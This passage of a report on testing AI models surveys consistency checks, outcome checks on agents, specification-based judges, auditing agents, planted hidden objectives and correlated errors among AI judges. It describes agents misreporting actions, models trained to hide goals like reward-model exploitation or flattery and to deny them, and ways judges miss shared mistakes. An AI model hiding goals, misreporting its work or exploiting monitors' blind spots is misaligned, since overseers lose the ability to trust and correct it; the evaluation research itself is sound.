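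This is metamorphic testing applied to a model. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, the tester finds a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the right answers, and checks that

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

These are some of the rules that Fluri and colleagues tried:

| Task | Rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging chess positions (Leela Chess Zero) | rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning | verdicts differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 0.09% of 200,000 positions |
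| Forecasting (GPT-4) | the chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | off by more than 20 points for 10.9% of 175 questions |
| Deciding on bail (GPT-3.5-turbo) | a worse criminal record doesn't turn a refusal into an approval | 78 of 1,560 suspects |

Leela plays better than any human, but some of its evaluations contradict each other in ways a beginner could see. When the researchers used a search that favoured larger contradictions instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large ones. A consistency rule can therefore help testers find inputs that cause failures, as well as recognise the failures.

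A model that learns to satisfy one rule may still break others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of a rule about conditional probabilities rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Both increases could be due to chance, and the second comes from only 51 sets of questions, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread to the other rules.

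Rules about ordinary language also raise more false alarms than rules about chess. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 rules from earlier papers, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". It ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of the rules, and the models broke the rule in 18% of tests on average. It also checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real failures. An automatic rewording can change a sentence's meaning, and then the answer should change too. The method still found some failures that tests with known answers had missed, because a model can answer the original question correctly and get the rewording wrong.

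In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewordings and repeated tries add to a test. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But when a model had to get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, the same five averaged 86%.

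Much of this drop comes from requiring all four answers in a family to be right. A model that gets 97% of questions right, and whose mistakes are independent, will get all four right in about 89% of families (0.97⁴). The 86% therefore doesn't mean that the models are erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

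Kelly and colleagues could count both consistent and inconsistent errors because they had the right answers. Someone who only compared the six tries at each question would have seen the inconsistent errors but missed the cases where the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They looked for questions on which a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further tries all repeated it. A detector that relied on variation between tries did about as well as guessing on these errors, and sometimes worse. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries, but about as many repeated ones. The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, was much smaller than the leading models of 2026, but if the trend continues, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of models' mistakes.

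### Checking what an agent changed

An AI agent that edits files, sends messages or spends money may misreport what it did. An outcome check examines the result instead of the agent's report. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues, an agent handles customer-service requests, and a program then compares the company's database with what it should contain. If the agent tells a customer that it has cancelled an order but hasn't, the comparison shows that the order is still active.

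Outcome checks make failures easier to recognize. A judge that reads only the conversation has to notice a false statement that looks true, while a program that reads the database can check for the wrong state directly. Voas and Miller similarly recommended that functions in ordinary programs return more of their internal state.

However, a check that inspects only the orders in a database would pass an agent that cancels the right order but also sends the customer's address to a stranger. A good outcome check therefore has to look for forbidden changes as well as required ones, as ToFu does when it records which files and network addresses a tool uses. Even such a check can't detect bad advice, which leaves no trace in a database.

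For programming agents, the usual outcome check is to run a project's tests on the new code. This check has all the weaknesses of those tests, so code can pass without solving the problem. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, sets a higher standard by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. A maintainer might reject working code because it is hard to read, duplicates an existing function or fixes a symptom instead of its cause, which was the complaint about many of the radare2 patches. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November.

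Asking what a maintainer would accept draws on knowledge that no test contains, but it also reintroduces human judgement. Two maintainers can disagree about the same change, and a project's standards may be unwritten.

### Judging against a written specification

Developers can write such standards down. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. A judge can compare a reply with it, much as Claude, in its proof about zlib, compared the program with the published definition of the format. Testers can also write prompts for each rule in a specification, which helps to trigger failures.

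A judge can do much better when it is given the standard an answer has to meet. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the information given to judges on seven public benchmarks. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of prices per square foot.

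Kumar and colleagues at the AI company Hosho tested three judges on one benchmark, averaging the share of bad items each judge flagged and the share of good items it passed. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source material and 78% to 80% with it. The choice of judge mattered far less, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Another of their experiments separated the effects of the source material and the requirements. All of the improvement in finding errors came from showing the judge the source. Stating the requirements did the most to reduce false alarms, cutting them by 3.6 per error-free answer. A specification alone may therefore do little to reduce missed failures if the judge can't see the facts it needs to apply it.

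An uninformed judge can make a system's answers worse. In an instruction-following test, a model revised its answers after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Just telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%. These measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them. The researchers wrote down predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested held as strongly as they had specified.

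A program can check whether a reply has fewer than 100 words, but it can't settle whether the reply shows enough care for the user. OpenAI moved further towards rules that programs can't check in October 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The change may be good for users, but it also gives judges more to disagree about.

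The five values can also conflict, as harm minimisation and human agency might when an adult asks how to fast for a week. One judge might fail a reply that gives instructions because fasting can be dangerous, and another might fail a refusal because adults can decide this for themselves. Both could cite the same document. Developers can add a rule for this case, but they can't write one for every request in advance.

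Several judges can agree on how to read a written standard and still miss what its writers meant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge on tasks with written scoring guides. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. One possible reason is that the human graders followed conventions missing from the guides, so judges that followed the text literally made the same mistakes. The data can't rule out other explanations, such as shared habits from training.

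### Agents that look for unlisted failures

A specification doesn't help much with a failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before its sycophantic update in 2025. Auditing agents try to fill such gaps by exploring a model's behaviour without a fixed list of questions.

Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore.
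2. An auditing model turns the instruction into a conversation with the tested model and adapts each message to the replies.
3. Petri scores the transcript for how concerning and how bizarre the behaviour was.
4. Someone reads the transcripts with the highest scores.

Long, adaptive conversations can trigger behaviour that single questions don't, and scoring for anything bizarre can flag a failure that nobody has named yet. Bloom, a related tool that Anthropic also released in 2025, generates scenarios to measure a particular behaviour, so it is more useful once someone knows what to look for.

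Both tools depend on the starting inputs people give them. They also rely on a model to recognise problems, so a transcript that repeatedly shows a failure would get a low score if the model classed that failure as normal. When an auditing agent finds no problems, its developers need another way to check whether any exist.

### Planting flaws to test the auditors

One way to test an audit is to train a known flaw into a model, as mutation testing plants bugs in code, and see whether auditors find it. Auditors have to trigger the behaviour and then recognise it, so this tests both steps.

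In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting mistakes in the system that scored its replies. Four teams that didn't know the aim investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

Three successes out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. If each team had a 50% chance of succeeding, at least three would succeed 31% of the time. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, which makes it hard to compare methods.

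In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. One behaviour was always flattering users, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged at least one guess to be right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

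Researchers need to check that a planted flaw works as intended, as Ballı found when a software setting ruined the false answers in a test of judges. To check theirs, Sheshadri and colleagues put each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and confirmed that it showed the behaviour more often than the original model.

These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
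|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Petri's summaries of earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes many varied texts for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool helped mainly by triggering more varied behaviour. Agents could have asked for such continuations themselves, but in two-thirds of the runs where they had that option, they never used it.

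Petri's poor result comes partly from how the agents used it. Those that read its summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own. Half of them also used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which its standard instructions emphasise. The summaries did help agents find one flaw, a tendency to agree with users even when they were wrong. Agents found it in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But for a flaw involving animal welfare, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. These results are for the first version of Petri with its default instructions, so later versions or better instructions might do better.

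Sometimes the evidence was there and the agent misread it. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. The behaviour had already been triggered, so more conversations would not have fixed the mistake.

Success rates also differ greatly between flaws, which the overall rates don't show. On one set of models biased against AI regulation, the basic agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, while agents with the best tools succeeded in 15. Repeated runs of one method can therefore keep missing the same flaw, whereas if each run had an independent 58% chance of finding any flaw, three runs would all miss it only about 7% of the time. A developer who has already run one method several times may learn more from trying a different one.

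AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms well. Every model had a planted flaw, and an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Also testing unaltered models would show how often auditors report problems that don't exist. Kaur's argument about clean results requires this measurement too.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow extra training can leave recognisable traces in a model, whereas a flaw from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Even among the planted flaws, success depended heavily on the training method. The average success rate across all the tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group is more like a real failure. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might find more.

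### Comparing versions and looking inside

Another approach is differential testing, in which developers give the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and look at where the replies differ. This helps them notice changes without knowing the right answer to each prompt. They have to compare many replies because even an unchanged model's answers vary between runs.

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a change without showing whether it is an improvement. In OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, users seemed to like the sycophantic version. Comparison also misses any bad behaviour that both versions share.

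Developers can also compare the versions' internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activity before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Such a comparison would help detect an unexpected effect of an update, provided the developer still has the earlier version.

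Evidence from inside a model can help testers recognise a problem when the model's replies look normal. In AuditBench, one tool listed concepts active inside a model, some of which concerned AI regulation. This prompted the agent to ask about regulation, and its success on those models rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A tool that described the activity in plain language raised it to 14 in 16.

But tools of this kind were less useful overall. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, made little difference on another, and lowered it by about four percentage points on the models that best resisted questioning. Tools that change a model's internal activity can also create false evidence. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to problems they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating these false confessions.

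A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to predict whether its answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that probes missed repeated errors more often than errors that varied, so the model's own activity didn't fully reveal the mistake. Adding the internal activity of a second model reading the same answer improved the probes. This works only to the extent that the second model doesn't make the same mistake.

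### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Most of these checks use a second model to judge replies, write prompts or conduct an audit. If that model has the same blind spots as the tested model, it may accept the failures it most needs to catch.

Knight and Leveson found shared failures in programs written by different people, and AI-written programs have them too. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On a typical problem, about 66% of pairs of faulty solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed number, the figure was 72%.

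The researchers then combined solutions by majority vote. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from an average of 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting produced 24% of the expected gain. Using different models therefore helped, but many of their failures still coincided.

This is indirect evidence about judges, because a model might recognise a mistake it would have made itself. Some tests are also harder than others, so failures can coincide without a shared way of thinking. But when the researchers read roughly 650 faulty solutions, they often found that different patterns of failure came from the same underlying mistake.

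Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap. The three strongest judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

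p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items, and the second judge would disagree with 92% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8% of items, and the second judge would disagree with only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

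Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. A judge model that relies on its own answers will mark a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially those from the same company as the judge.

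It's less clear whether better models share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that they do, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). But in the study of AI-written code, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, possibly because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. Tan and colleagues also found little overlap between two models' repeated errors. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that the first model consistently got wrong. The overlap seems to depend on the task and the models, so developers have to measure it for the judge they plan to use.

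The problem is smaller when the judge doesn't have to work out the answer itself. A judge that sees the passages about building costs can compare the reply with them even if it knows nothing about houses. For the same reason, the program that checks a database after a customer-service task can't share a language model's misconceptions, though it may have its own faults.

A much stronger judge can help too. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers that a model had improved with user feedback to ones it had improved without it. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the feedback version 81% of the time, compared with 68% when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, the figures were about 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54% for Gemini 3 Flash itself.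 The stronger judge added very little when the two models were close in ability, and the developers of the most capable model have no stronger judge to use.

Choosing a judge from another company may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) used probes to see which claims 15 models treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker judges to a group of strong ones provided more independent information, but made the majority vote less accurate than that of the three strongest judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

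Contradictions can expose some of the mistakes that AI judges share, even when no one knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave judges pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, they can't be distinguished from two judges that are right without knowing the answer. In the researchers' illustration, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one, so the contradictions reveal six of the shared mistakes but not the other four.

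Finding mistakes that judges share requires some answers that people already trust, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to measure how often these mistakes occur. Checking only the cases where judges disagree misses shared mistakes, so people also need to read some of the replies that every judge passed. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to suggest which ones to read first. Given a false claim and a true one that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only about 65% of the time on new ones.
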